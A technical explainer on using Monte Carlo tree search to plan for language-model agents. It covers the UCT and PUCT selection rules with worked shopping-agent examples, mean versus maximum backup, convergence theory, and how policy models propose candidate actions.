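# Monte Carlo tree search in language-model planning agents: choosing what to explore from accumulated simulation results

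## Planning as search through a tree of possible actions

Monte Carlo tree search is a method for choosing what to do next by trying out possible sequences of actions. The program builds a tree whose branches are alternative courses of action and runs many trials through it. It records how often it has tried each branch and how well those trials went on average, and uses these records to choose which branch to try next. The method comes from computer Go, where programs had played weakly for decades until it was introduced. Since 2023, researchers have also used it to plan for language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model writes commands to act on something outside itself, such as a website or a search engine.

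### An agent that picks one action at a time

The simplest language-model agents do not search. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known design of this kind. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then writes either a thought, which only adds to the text, or an action, which is sent to the environment and returns an observation. The loop then repeats with the longer text. It has no step for comparing an action with its alternatives, and the agent returns to an earlier point only if the model writes an action that leads back there.

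A shopping task illustrates the risk. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated store with 1.18 million products from Amazon. An agent receives a written request, types a search query, opens product pages, chooses options and presses a buy button, which ends the run. The environment then computes a reward between 0 and 1. The reward is higher when the purchase matches a larger share of the requested attributes and options and when it is within the price limit, and it is reduced if the product is the wrong type.

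In one task from the ReAct experiments, two agents had to buy a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. They typed the same query and saw the same results. The baseline agent, which writes actions without thoughts, opened the top result, a pack of 100 strawberry-banana crisps at $85. That page offered an apple-and-cinnamon flavour but no choice of pack size, and the price was over the limit. The only good move left was to go back, but the agent pressed the buy button and scored 0.125. The ReAct agent first wrote a thought comparing three of the listed products, then opened the third, found both the flavour and the sixteen-pack among its options, and scored 1.0.

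A ReAct agent's thoughts can prevent a bad click. Over 500 test instructions, they raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%, compared with 59.6% for expert human shoppers. But they don't make the agent better at undoing a bad move. Yao, Zhao and colleagues read 50 failed runs on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several Wikipedia passages. They attributed 47% of the failures to reasoning errors, which include repeating the same thoughts and actions in a loop, and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model struggled to recover. They suspected that the loops came from always taking the model's most probable continuation, and suggested that a decoding method that keeps several candidates might help.

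Researchers also disagree about where ReAct's gains come from. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes them to the close resemblance between the prompt's worked examples and the task, rather than to the interleaving of thoughts with actions. Even swapping in synonyms affected the results. If this is right, the model's first proposal is least reliable on unfamiliar tasks, where an agent most needs to be able to backtrack.

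### The same task as a tree

The two banana-chip runs form a single tree. Each *node* in the tree holds the task and everything the agent has done and observed up to that point. The root holds the request and an empty search page. An *action*, here a query or a click, leads from one node to the next. The two runs share the root and the results page, then one goes to the strawberry-banana listing and the other to the banana crisps. A complete path of actions and observations is a *trajectory*, and the number that a trial yields is its *return*. These two trajectories had returns of 0.125 and 1.0.

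Building such a tree takes two models, or one model in two roles. The *policy model* is the language model that proposes the next actions from a node. ReAct requests one proposal at a time, but a search would request several at the results page, such as a click on each of the top three products. The *evaluator model* scores how promising or correct a node or trajectory looks. The *search budget* limits the number of trials, nodes or tokens, or the time, that the search can use. With a budget of one trajectory, the agent has to commit to each action as it comes. With a larger budget, it can open the $85 listing, see the price, return to the results page and open something else.

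Yao, Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to measuring the most that search could help. They wrote a program with access to the hidden reward that tried every product in the search results with every combination of options, then bought the best. Using the request itself as the query, it succeeded on 85.4% of instructions, while a simple rule that typed the same query and bought the first result succeeded on 9.6%. Given unlimited trials and a perfect way to score them, trying more of what was already on the screen would therefore have avoided most of the failures in this store. Practical search methods have neither advantage. The program took hundreds or thousands of steps per task, compared with an average of 4.5 for their trained agent, and no real shopper can look up the hidden reward.

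### One simulation in four phases

Monte Carlo tree search runs a limited number of *simulations*. Each simulation is one pass from the root to a node that the search tries out and scores, and it has four phases.

- **Selection:** starting at the root, the search repeatedly moves to the child node that the records so far favour, with an allowance for children it has rarely tried, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
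- **Expansion:** the policy model proposes actions from that node, and the search adds the resulting nodes to the tree.
- **Rollout:** the search plays on from a new node to an end state, such as a purchase, and obtains a return.
- **Backup:** the search carries the return back up the path, raising each node's *visit count* N by one and updating its *mean value* Q, the average return of the simulations that have passed through it.

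Some systems skip the rollout and use an evaluator's score for the new node. Many papers call the last phase backpropagation, although it changes no network weights. Papers also divide the phases slightly differently. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a review of the method's first years, lists descent, roll-out, update and growth, with the new node joining the tree at the end.

Suppose the first simulation of the shopping task passes through the strawberry-banana listing and the second through the banana crisps. The results page then has a visit count of 2 and a mean value of 0.5625, while its two children have one visit each and values of 0.125 and 1.0. Later simulations will favour the crisps, though the other listing stays in the tree. The search would stop if it had a true return of 1.0, but usually it has only an estimate and must continue. Each new simulation revises these numbers,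 whereas a *static score*, which an evaluator gives a node once on creation, stays the same whatever the search later finds below it.

### From Go to language agents

Chess programs had long worked by looking some moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a hand-built formula. This approach worked poorly in Go, where a position offers about 250 legal moves, a game lasts about 150 moves, and nobody had found a good formula for scoring an unfinished board. An alternative was to play the game out from a position many times with random moves and average the results.

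The name Monte Carlo tree search dates from 2006, when Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* combined such random games with a growing tree. For each node in the tree, his program, Crazy Stone, recorded the number of games that had passed through it and the sum of their results. Earlier programs had saved time by pruning, or permanently discarding, moves that looked poor after some random games. Coulom thought this dangerous, because a move can look bad until the search discovers a strong follow-up. Crazy Stone simulated poor-looking moves less often but always gave them some chance of being chosen. Coulom noted that an algorithm by Chang, Fu and Marcus worked similarly. On the small 9×9 board, Crazy Stone won a tournament, though Coulom thought much of this was luck, and it won 61% of its games against Indigo, a program that pruned. Against GNU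 Go, which used older search methods, it won only 25%, rising to 36% when it had four times as much time.

In the same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári published UCT, the selection rule on which many later versions are based, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. They treated the choice at each node like a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler must balance playing the best machine so far against testing the others, in case early bad luck has hidden a better one. They proved that the probability of choosing a wrong action at the root approaches zero as simulations accumulate, though this may take a very long time, according to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*. Even so, within about five years programs built on these ideas rose from weak amateur play to professional level on the 9×9 board and strong amateur level on the full board.

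*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) presented AlphaGo, which added neural networks to tree search. A policy network gave each legal move a prior probability, and a value network predicted the winner from a position. AlphaGo scored new nodes by combining the value network's prediction with the result of a fast rollout. It won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which merged the two networks into one, learned entirely from games against itself, and used the network's estimate in place of rollouts.

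Tree search methods for prompted language models appeared in 2023. In May, Tree of Thoughts searched over written reasoning steps that the model itself had scored, and RAP ran Monte Carlo tree search on outcomes that the model predicted. In October, *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATS, which searches with actions in a real environment. None of the three methods required retraining the model.

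### How language agents differ from Go programs

A Go program can list every legal move, but a shopping agent can list only the buttons on a page, not the infinitely many search queries it could type. One WebShop request was for white blackout shades 66 inches wide and 66 inches high. The trained agent typed 65 inches for the width, opened one product and bought it, scoring 0.2 in three steps. A human shopper opened a product, went back, shortened the query to "66 x 66 blackout shades" because listings tend to abbreviate units, and scored 1.0 in eight steps. Tree search can try that shorter query only if the policy model writes it.

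Outcomes are also harder to judge than in Go, where the rules determine the winner and a rollout played to the end yields a true result, however poor the moves. WebShop computes its reward from product attributes that the agent never sees, and a live shop provides no such reward. Outside benchmarks, a search often has to rely on an evaluator model, which in LATS is the same language model that proposes the actions. Averaging reduces random error, but if the evaluator consistently prefers the wrong product, more simulations will only reinforce the error. In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judge tree search most effective where something reliable can check the final answer, as unit tests do for code.

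Language agents also simulate far more slowly than game programs, because each step requires a large model to generate text and, often, a website or a program to respond. Silver, Huang and colleagues timed AlphaGo's rollout policy at two microseconds per move, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second. Wei and colleagues give 20 to 50 rollouts as typical for agents. Coulom's program Crazy Stone did not let the accumulated values steer the choice of moves at a node until the node had as many visits as the board has points, which is 81 on a 9×9 board. A language agent's entire search may therefore include fewer rollouts than Crazy Stone required at one node. Such a short search can work only to the extent that the policy model's few proposals are already much better than random moves, and the convergence proof for UCT provides little assurance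 for searches of this length.

Finally, a search has to be able to return to an earlier state. A Go program does this by keeping a copy of the board. Zhou and colleagues point out that reverting is just as easy in many text-only tasks, since pasting the earlier text into the prompt restores the earlier state. It is nearly as easy in WebShop, where the same query always returns the same results and no purchase is real. On a live site, stock and prices change between visits, and the agent cannot unsend an order or a message. Zhou and colleagues list the need to revert as one of their method's two main limitations, along with the amount of computation it requires. An agent that cannot revert has to restrict its trials to harmless actions or rehearse actions in a *world model*, which predicts the state an action would lead to.

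## How visit counts and average returns choose the next branch

The search chooses between a node's children using only their visit counts N and mean values Q. The usual method is UCT, which adds to Q a bonus for children that the search has rarely tried. This is a compromise between always picking the highest Q, which could abandon a good action that fails on its first trial, and dividing the trials equally, which would use most of a small budget on poor actions.

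### From slot machines to UCT

UCT derives from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines. Theorists judge a strategy by its *regret*, the expected difference between what the best machine alone would have paid and what the strategy collects. Some regret is unavoidable, since finding the best machine means playing the others. Kocsis and Szepesvári cite a proof that, for a large class of payouts, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays. They count a strategy as a solution if its regret grows within a constant factor of that rate.

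UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), the strategy they built on, meets this standard. It computes the highest average payout that is still plausible for each machine given the results so far, then plays the machine with the highest value. By Hoeffding's inequality, if a machine pays between 0 and 1 and has been played s times independently, the probability that its true mean exceeds its observed average by more than ε is at most exp(−2sε²). UCB1 sets this bound to t⁻⁴ after t plays in total, so that the risk of error shrinks as the game goes on. Solving exp(−2sε²) = t⁻⁴ gives ε = √(2 ln t / s), which UCB1 adds to the observed average as a bonus.

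A machine can therefore rank first because it has paid well or because the gambler has hardly played it. Either is a good reason to play it again. If the machine is good, the gambler wins. Otherwise, the extra play shrinks its bonus and usually its average, and another machine takes the lead.

In the tree, where actions take the place of machines and returns the place of payouts, the rule becomes:

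UCT = Q(child) + w · √( ln N(parent) / N(child) )

The constant w sets the weight of the bonus. A value of √2, about 1.414, gives UCB1's own bonus, and some language-model systems use it, including the one in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026). Because N(child) is in the denominator under a square root, a child needs four times as many visits to halve its bonus. Each visit to a sibling raises N(parent), and with it the logarithm, so the bonus of a child that is passed over slowly rises. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that the logarithm is used because its increases get smaller, so the search returns to old actions less and less often, but it has no upper limit, so every action eventually gets another turn.

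After a simulation with return r, the backup changes both numbers for every node on the path:

N ← N + 1, then Q ← Q + (r − Q) / N

This is the ordinary average, written so the program doesn't have to store old returns. The second return moves Q halfway towards its own value, and the twentieth moves it only a twentieth of the way.

Systems differ in how they start the count. An evaluator often scores a new node before any simulation has passed through it, and a search can treat that score as a first visit. Zhou and colleagues write the update for LATS as V = (V_old · (N − 1) + r) / N. If N starts at zero, the first return replaces the evaluator's score. The counterfactual-recourse system gives unvisited nodes an infinite UCT value, so the search must try every child of a node once before repeating any. These first visits use a small share of the simulations in a long search. But in a tree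 with five children per node, visiting all 5 nodes at the first level and all 25 at the second takes 30 simulations, which may be the whole budget.

### Four choices by hand

Suppose a shopping agent's results page has three children, A, B and C, each a click on a different product. An evaluator gives them first scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, and the search counts each score as one visit, so the page starts with N = 3. With w = 1, every child has the same bonus, √(ln 3 / 1) = 1.048, so A leads. Suppose also that the next trials of A, B and C return 0, 1 and 0 respectively. Each cell of the table gives Q plus the bonus.

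| Simulation | N(parent) | A | B | C | Choice | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.700 + 1.048 = 1.748 | 0.500 + 1.048 = 1.548 | 0.400 + 1.048 = 1.448 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.350 + 0.833 = 1.183 | 0.500 + 1.177 = 1.677 | 0.400 + 1.177 = 1.577 | B | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.350 + 0.897 = 1.247 | 0.750 + 0.897 = 1.647 | 0.400 + 1.269 = 1.669 | C | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.350 + 0.947 = 1.297 | 0.750 + 0.947 = 1.697 | 0.200 + 0.947 = 1.147 | B | |

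A's failure lowers its total from 1.748 to 1.183. Its average drops from 0.7 to (0.7 + 0) / 2 = 0.35, and its second visit cuts its bonus from 1.048 to 0.833. The totals for B and C rise slightly because N(parent) has gone from 3 to 4, although there are no new results for either. Ranking the products by their first scores alone would still put A first.

On the third choice, the search selects C, even though B has just succeeded and has a higher average return, 0.75 against 0.4. C scores 1.669 and B scores 1.647 because C has one visit and B has two. The search returns to B only after C has failed as well.

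With w = 0.1, the third choice would have been B again, since the totals would have been 0.840 for B and 0.527 for C. If B kept returning 1, the search would not revisit C until 0.1 · √(ln N(parent)) made up a gap of about 0.6. That happens when ln N(parent) reaches 36, after about four quadrillion simulations, so in practice UCT may never revisit an action, even though it is guaranteed to do so eventually.

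### When the bonus outweighs the values

Most language-agent searches are short enough that the exploration bonus outweighs differences in average return, Q. With 10 visits to the parent and 3 to a child, the child's bonus at w = 1 is √(2.303 / 3) = 0.88. If returns lie between 0 and 1, few differences in Q are that large. Equal bonuses cancel out, so only the difference between siblings' bonuses affects the choice. A sibling with a single visit has a bonus of 1.52, so it will be chosen next unless its average is at least 0.64 below that of the child with three visits. With w = 1, a search of this size mostly equalises the visit counts, and the average returns mainly affect the order in which children are visited.

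Longer searches reduce the exploration bonus's influence only slowly. A child needs more than w² · ln N(parent) / Δ² visits before its bonus falls below a gap Δ in average return. With w = 1, Δ = 0.2 and 30 simulations, the threshold is about 85 visits, nearly three times the number of simulations in the whole search.

*MASTER* (2025), which describes a planning system made of several language-model agents, also argues that the exploration term tends to dominate because such systems perform far fewer backups than the original method and the logarithm is steep when its argument is small. It therefore varies the weight of the bonus with the model's confidence in its first score, so that the search explores more where the model is unsure. *SELT* (2025) changes both terms. It pulls the average of a rarely visited node towards the average of the whole tree, as if the node had already had a few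 typical returns. It also replaces N(parent) in the bonus with the node's own visit count. A node with one visit then gets no bonus, since ln 1 = 0, and visits to a node's siblings no longer increase its bonus. This pushes the search deeper, as intended, but it also removes the mechanism that brings the search back to neglected actions.

More exploration can sometimes help, however. A diffusion language model can fill in the parts of a text in any order, and *Can I Have Your Order?* (2026) used tree search to choose that order. Raising the exploration constant improved performance by 13.6%, while raising the number of simulations from 30 to 270 added less than 2%. The best setting probably depends on how accurate the search's early scores are. If they are accurate, a large exploration bonus wastes trials on actions that were rightly ranked low, but if they aren't, those trials can reveal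 good actions that were ranked too low.

The right w also depends on the scale of the returns, which makes published values hard to compare. *Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization* (2025) uses an evaluator model that gives scores from −1 to 10 in its code-writing search. A bonus of 0.88 is decisive on a scale from 0 to 1 but minor on a scale 11 points wide, where w would have to be 11 times as large to have the same effect.

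### PUCT: weighting the bonus by a prior

UCT gives the same bonus to all children with the same number of visits, however implausible some of them look. AlphaGo and AlphaZero used a variant, PUCT, that also takes into account the prior probability P that the policy model assigns to each action:

PUCT = Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

Here ΣN is the total number of visits to all the children and N is the child's own count. The bonus is proportional to P, so an action with a prior of 0.6 gets six times the bonus of an equally visited action with a prior of 0.1. Dividing by 1 + N, with no square root, makes the bonus fall faster with each visit than in UCT. But √(ΣN) grows much faster than a logarithm, so a neglected action's bonus recovers sooner. The 1 in the denominator keeps the bonus finite for an unvisited child, so PUCT doesn't have to try every child once.

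Suppose the policy model gives A, B and C priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and c = 1. The first scores and the next returns are the same as before.

| Simulation | A | B | C | Choice | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.220 | 0.760 | 0.487 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.500 | B | 1 |
| 3 | 0.797 | 0.974 | 0.512 | B | |

PUCT selects B again at the point where UCT tried C. If B kept returning 1, PUCT would not try C for well over a hundred simulations. This saves simulations if the policy model is right about C, but if C is the best product, a search of typical length will end without trying it.

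PUCT bonuses also tend to be smaller. With ten visits in total, three of them to the child, and a prior of 0.2, the PUCT bonus is 0.16 · c, compared with 0.88 · w for UCT. This helps explain why designers choose larger constants for PUCT. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, mention 2 and 4 as examples, and Wei and colleagues give a range of 1 to 4 for mathematics and advise a high value for agents.

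### What counts as a visit

Both rules assume that a node's children are different options. This holds in Go, but a language model can write the same step in several wordings, and the search then keeps a separate count for each. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, call this "count fragmentation". In one of their search trees for a mathematics problem, branches A and B used the same substitution and reached the same quadratic equation, while C took a different approach. A had eight visits, and B and C had one each. UCT therefore gave B the same large bonus as C, although the search had already explored B's idea eight times through A.

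They showed that if every inferior option in an ordinary bandit appears in m equivalent versions, UCB1 with a separate count for each version has, in the long run, m times the regret of UCB1 with a shared count. They also extended the result to trees.

Sharing counts requires a way to recognise that two texts express the same idea. Zhang and colleagues used the policy model's internal representation of the text. Each time a representation occurs, their program pairs it with a new random string of +1s and −1s, and a small added network learns to predict the string from the representation. Because the strings are random, the network's best prediction is the average of those it has seen for similar inputs. The mean square of an average of n such strings is about 1/n, so the program can use the size of the output to estimate roughly how often similar representations have occurred. It uses this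 estimate in place of N in the bonus.

With the policy model held fixed, the new counts raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.79 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.71 points for Qwen3-4B. But Zhang and colleagues had trained both policies with the new counts, which may have favoured those counts in the comparison. The gains are modest, but they come from the bonus alone, which suggests that ordinary visit counts misdirect some of the search.

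### Mean or maximum backup

The running mean is a suitable estimate of an action's value when outcomes are random and the next one has to be accepted. If an action succeeds in three trials out of ten, its value is about 0.3. But a planning agent can often repeat a trajectory that has already succeeded. Suppose one action has led to returns of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and another to 0.5 four times. Mean backup favours the second action, whose mean is 0.5 rather than 0.25. If the agent can repeat the trajectory that returned 1 and expect the same result, however, the three failures are irrelevant and the first action is better.

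Maximum backup updates each node with Q ← max(Q, r), which keeps the best return found below it. In the shopping example, B would have had a value of 1 after its success instead of 0.75, and UCT would have selected B again immediately, with a total of 1.897 against 1.669 for C.

Tang, Chen and Lan (2026), in *Agent Alpha*, compared maximum and mean backup on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software. Their agent used GPT-5-mini, five proposed actions per node and at most 20 iterations. It succeeded on 64.27% of tasks with maximum backup and on 45.42% with mean backup. Agent S3, which uses no tree but picks the best of three complete attempts, scored 54.29% with the same model, higher than the version with mean backup. Tang and colleagues explain that the aim is to find one successful trajectory, and that averaging in the results of poor siblings lowers the value of a promising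 path.

Averaging may not account for the whole difference of 19 points. Agent Alpha's bonus is c · √(ΣN / (1 + N)), which doesn't shrink as the search goes on. A child that receives half of all visits keeps a bonus of about 1.4 · c indefinitely. The search therefore keeps giving a fixed share of its simulations to inferior children. With maximum backup, those simulations only waste time, but with mean backup they also lower the value of every node above them. Mean backup with ordinary UCT, whose bonus shrinks, might have done better.

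Maximum backup also has a weakness, because a value can never fall. In the shopping example, A would have kept its first score of 0.7 even after its trial returned 0. This is harmless when each return is a true result, such as a passed test suite. When returns are an evaluator's estimates, the maximum tends to select a score that is too high. If five trajectories are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest score will be too high by 0.23 on average. With twenty trajectories, the excess is 0.37. The mean has no such bias, and its error shrinks as scores accumulate. A similar problem arises if the environment is unpredictable, since a path that worked once may have been lucky.

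Designers have mostly chosen how to combine simulation results according to the task. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026), a comparison of methods for improving programs step by step, passes the score of a program's best descendant up the tree, because the search aims to find a single good program. Wei and colleagues associate averages or sums with mathematics, maxima with code that tests can check, and minima with answers built from retrieved documents, where the result depends on the weakest step. For agents they list a maximum of averages, which RAP uses in its reasoning tasks. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) introduced RAP in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* and gave every step a reward. To value an action, they averaged the rewards along each path that continued from it, so that long paths had no advantage, and took the highest average.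 Wei and colleagues list LATS in the same category, although Zhou and colleagues' formula for it is a plain running mean.

### Choosing what to do when the search ends

When the budget runs out, the agent must act, and the selection rule no longer suits the choice because exploration is over. Go programs commonly play the most-visited move, because a move collects many visits only if its average stays high over many trials, while a single lucky return can produce a high average. The 2006 version of UCT instead returns the action with the highest average. A third option is to ignore these statistics and follow the best single trajectory the search found.

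In the shopping example, A, B and C are tied at two visits each after the third simulation. Choosing by highest average or by best trajectory would select B. Ties and near-ties are typical of small searches because the bonus keeps the counts close together, so the most-visited rule loses much of its advantage in them.

Hao and colleagues considered three ways of extracting a plan from RAP's tree: following the highest Q down from the root, taking the path of the iteration with the highest reward, or taking the path to the most-visited leaf. They report that the highest-reward path often worked best, but give no figures for the comparison. This was likely in Blocksworld, a task about stacking blocks in a given order, because a plan received a very large extra reward when its predicted final state met every condition of the goal. The highest-reward path was therefore one that appeared to succeed.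 Where only the final answer matters, as in school mathematics, the search can also pool the answers from all its iterations, which raised RAP's accuracy on the GSM8K benchmark from 48.6% to 51.6%.

When the environment can confirm success, LATS stops at the first successful trajectory, which amounts to taking the best one. In programming tasks, it finishes the search and submits the solution with the highest value, meaning the share of tests passed. The language model writes those tests itself, usually four per problem, so their quality limits how reliable the final choice can be.

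Taking the best trajectory commits the agent to a whole plan, while the other rules can choose one action at a time and search again after seeing its result. Committing to a whole plan makes sense if the agent can replay it exactly and its score is reliable. On a live website, taking one action and checking its result is safer.

A deeper mismatch between the bandit problem and planning is that the gambler pays for every bad play, while a planner's trials are often simulations that use only computation. UCB1 is suited to the gambler because it limits losses during play, but the planner needs a good final choice. Extra trials of a close rival can help the planner make that choice, even though they would lose the gambler money. Domshlak and Feldman argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best fit for an agent that has to decide its next action online. Other rules aim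 directly at the final choice, such as Sequential Halving, which repeatedly discards the worse half of the candidates.

### The convergence theorem and its conditions

The best-known argument for UCT is that it eventually finds the right action. Kocsis and Szepesvári stated the result for a problem that ends after D steps, with K actions in every state and each reward between 0 and 1. The search multiplies the UCB1 bonus by D because the total reward along a path can reach D. As the number of simulations n grows, the error in the estimated value at the root shrinks in proportion to ln(n)/n, and the probability of choosing a wrong action there goes to zero as a power of 1/n.

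This is hard to prove because the payouts drift. The return from an action near the root depends on choices further down the tree, which change as the search accumulates results. Kocsis and Szepesvári worked up from the lowest nodes, which are ordinary bandits. They argued that if the averages at one level converge quickly enough, so do those at the level above.

Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) showed in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* that one step of that proof relies on an independence condition that doesn't hold. They added that the averages are unlikely to settle as quickly as the proof requires, since they don't even for ordinary bandits. To repair the result, they replaced the bonus √(ln t / s), where t counts visits to the parent and s visits to the child, with one proportional to t^(1/4) / s^(1/2), and proved that the estimate at the root then converges. According to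 *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), later work extended the analysis from deterministic to non-deterministic problems. The change matters little for short searches. With t = 10 and s = 3, ignoring constants, the new bonus is 1.03 and the original is 0.88. But RAP and LATS don't use the new bonus, so the repaired proof doesn't strictly apply to them. Shah and colleagues note that the bonus in AlphaGo Zero, √t / s, is closer to theirs.

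Convergence can also be extremely slow. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a bad case for UCT, a chain of D decisions in which the search can stop or continue at each step. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of almost 1, and the reward for stopping falls a little at each later step until it reaches 0 at the last. Continuing to the end gives a reward of 1. Any trial that continues but stops before the end earns less than stopping at the first step would have, so it counts as evidence against continuing.

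Orseau and Munos later corrected an oversight in the original proof. Their inequalities imply that, in a chain of 16 steps, the search must choose to continue from the root at least 2¹⁴ = 16,384 times before it finds the best outcome. UCT needs at least exp(16,384 / 512) = e³² simulations, or about 80 trillion, to do so. Trying all 65,536 paths in a complete binary tree of that depth would be far quicker. Orseau and Munos derived a similar bound for AlphaZero's rule, assuming that both actions have a prior of one half. A policy model that favoured continuing could avoid this delay, as could a search that never repeats a finished trajectory.

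Such cases are contrived. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) observes that worst-case analyses of this kind do not explain why UCT plays Go well with a limited number of iterations. The convergence theorem does not explain it either, and its conditions mostly fail for a language agent.

The theorem assumes that all K actions are in the tree. A language agent's tree contains only the few actions that the policy model proposed, so the search can at most converge on the best of those. *PiLLar* (2026), a system that matches the columns of pivot tables, restores the guarantee by replacing the language model's proposal with a random modification with a small fixed probability, so that every candidate eventually enters the tree. This works because the set of possible matchings is finite, but random edits to a search query or a paragraph of reasoning would almost never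 produce anything useful.

The returns must also be unbiased, at least in the long run. Shah and colleagues give the error at the root after n simulations as δ · ε₀ plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n, where ε₀ is the evaluator's error at the edge of the tree and δ is a factor below 1 that depends on the tree's depth. More simulations shrink only the second term. *Optimizing Prompt Sequences* obtains the classical logarithmic regret for a language-model search, but only by assuming that the evaluator's scores are independent and that their average is the true value. Independence is doubtful in systems such as LATS and Agent Alpha, which feed written reflections on earlier attempts into later ones.

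The theorem concerns the limit of many simulations, but RAP ran only 10 or 20 iterations and LATS between 8 and 50. Kocsis and Szepesvári also give a bound for finite searches, on the expected number of times that UCB1 picks an inferior action. For a single decision between two actions whose values differ by 0.2, the bound after 30 simulations is about 2,700, which is uninformative because UCB1 can pick the inferior action at most 30 times.

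Short searches can still succeed. In Blocksworld problems that need six moves, with up to 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sequences, RAP found a correct plan within 20 iterations 42% of the time. Convergence cannot explain this result, but RAP's rewards gave the search good guidance from the first iteration because they combined the language model's probability for each move with a count of the goal conditions already met.

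## The policy model: which actions enter the tree

A search can choose only among the actions its policy model proposes, so every system needs a good way to reduce the model's unbounded output to a few children per node.

### From free text to five children

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical procedure for web agents. The agent works on copies of shopping, forum and other sites, and every action must take one of twelve forms, such as clicking an element, typing text into it, going back or stopping with an answer. At each page, the program sends GPT-4o the task and a screenshot with a number on every clickable element, then samples 20 responses, each containing written reasoning followed by an action. The program discards the reasoning and keeps the five most frequent actions. Carrying out each of these actions creates a child of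 the current node. The paper uses best-first search, but the same procedure would work with UCT.

Two settings control how varied the 20 responses are. The temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, while a lower value would favour the most likely tokens. The top-p setting of 0.95 restricts each choice to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. The program never samples a token outside that set, so it can't produce an action that needs one, however many responses it samples.

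Suppose that on a page of search results, the model proposes clicking product A in eight responses, B in five, C in three, opening the next page in two, going back in one and typing a new query in one. Only five of these six actions can enter the tree, so the program must drop one of the last two arbitrarily. If only the new query would have found the right product, the search has a 50% chance of dropping the action it needed.

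Merging is also easier for clicks than for text, because two clicks on the same element are identical, while two queries with the same words in a different order count as separate actions. Votes for a typed action are therefore split among its variants, which makes each more likely to be dropped. If both variants are kept, the search wastes visits on duplicates, as in the count fragmentation described earlier.

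### What sampling leaves out

If the policy model writes the right action 10% of the time, there is a 12% chance that 20 samples will all miss it. The chance is 36% if the model writes it 5% of the time, and 67% at 2%. An action that does appear must still be sampled often enough to be added to the tree. The exploration bonus cannot recover an action that was left out, because it only affects the choice among actions already in the tree.

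The losses compound along a path. If a task needs five particular actions in a row and each has a 90% chance of being among the children, the whole path is available only 59% of the time, whatever the search budget. Most tasks can be done in more than one way, so the upper limit on the success rate is usually higher.

Keeping more children at each node improves the best result the search can reach, but leaves less of the budget for each child. *TSLM* (2026) describes a language model trained with five alternatives at each step. Allowing it ten alternatives raised its convergence rate from 67.2% to 71.1%, although the extra branches could have added noise when the search examined only the first few finished candidates.

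### Counts and probabilities as priors

Koh and colleagues used the counts only to pick the five children, but the counts can also supply the prior P in PUCT. In the example above, if the new query is dropped, the remaining 19 votes give A a prior of 0.42, B 0.26, C 0.16, the next page 0.11 and going back 0.05. These estimates are rough because, for an action with a true probability of 25%, the standard error from 20 samples is about 10 percentage points.

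If the model's provider reveals token probabilities, the program can compute a prior without repeated sampling. The probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. This penalises long actions. At 80% per token, a three-token click has a probability of 0.51 and a ten-token query 0.11. *Tree-Planner* (2023) adds up the weights of sampled paths that lead to the same action, then normalises the totals so that they sum to one.

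*Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2025) avoids the length problem by numbering the actions. Its method, MC-DML, plays text adventure games whose software lists the valid commands at each step. GPT-3.5 reads the numbered list and answers with a single number, and the program reads the log probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens for that answer. Commands whose numbers are not among them get a log probability of −10. The program then divides all the values by 5 and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function.

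The division flattens the prior considerably. Suppose there are 16 commands, and the model gives one almost all the probability while the other 15 are all at −10. The division raises the prior of each of the 15 from about 0.00005 to 0.045 and lowers the favourite's to 0.33. An overconfident model can therefore delay the search in trying an action but can hardly prevent it from doing so.

A prior can still misdirect a search for a long time. VLAPS, a planner for robot arms, samples short sequences of movements from a policy and tries them in a simulator. It selects by prior and visit count alone, with no value term, so when the policy favours a poor movement, only the slow build-up of visits can steer the search away from it. *V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that predicts each resulting state's chance of leading to success.

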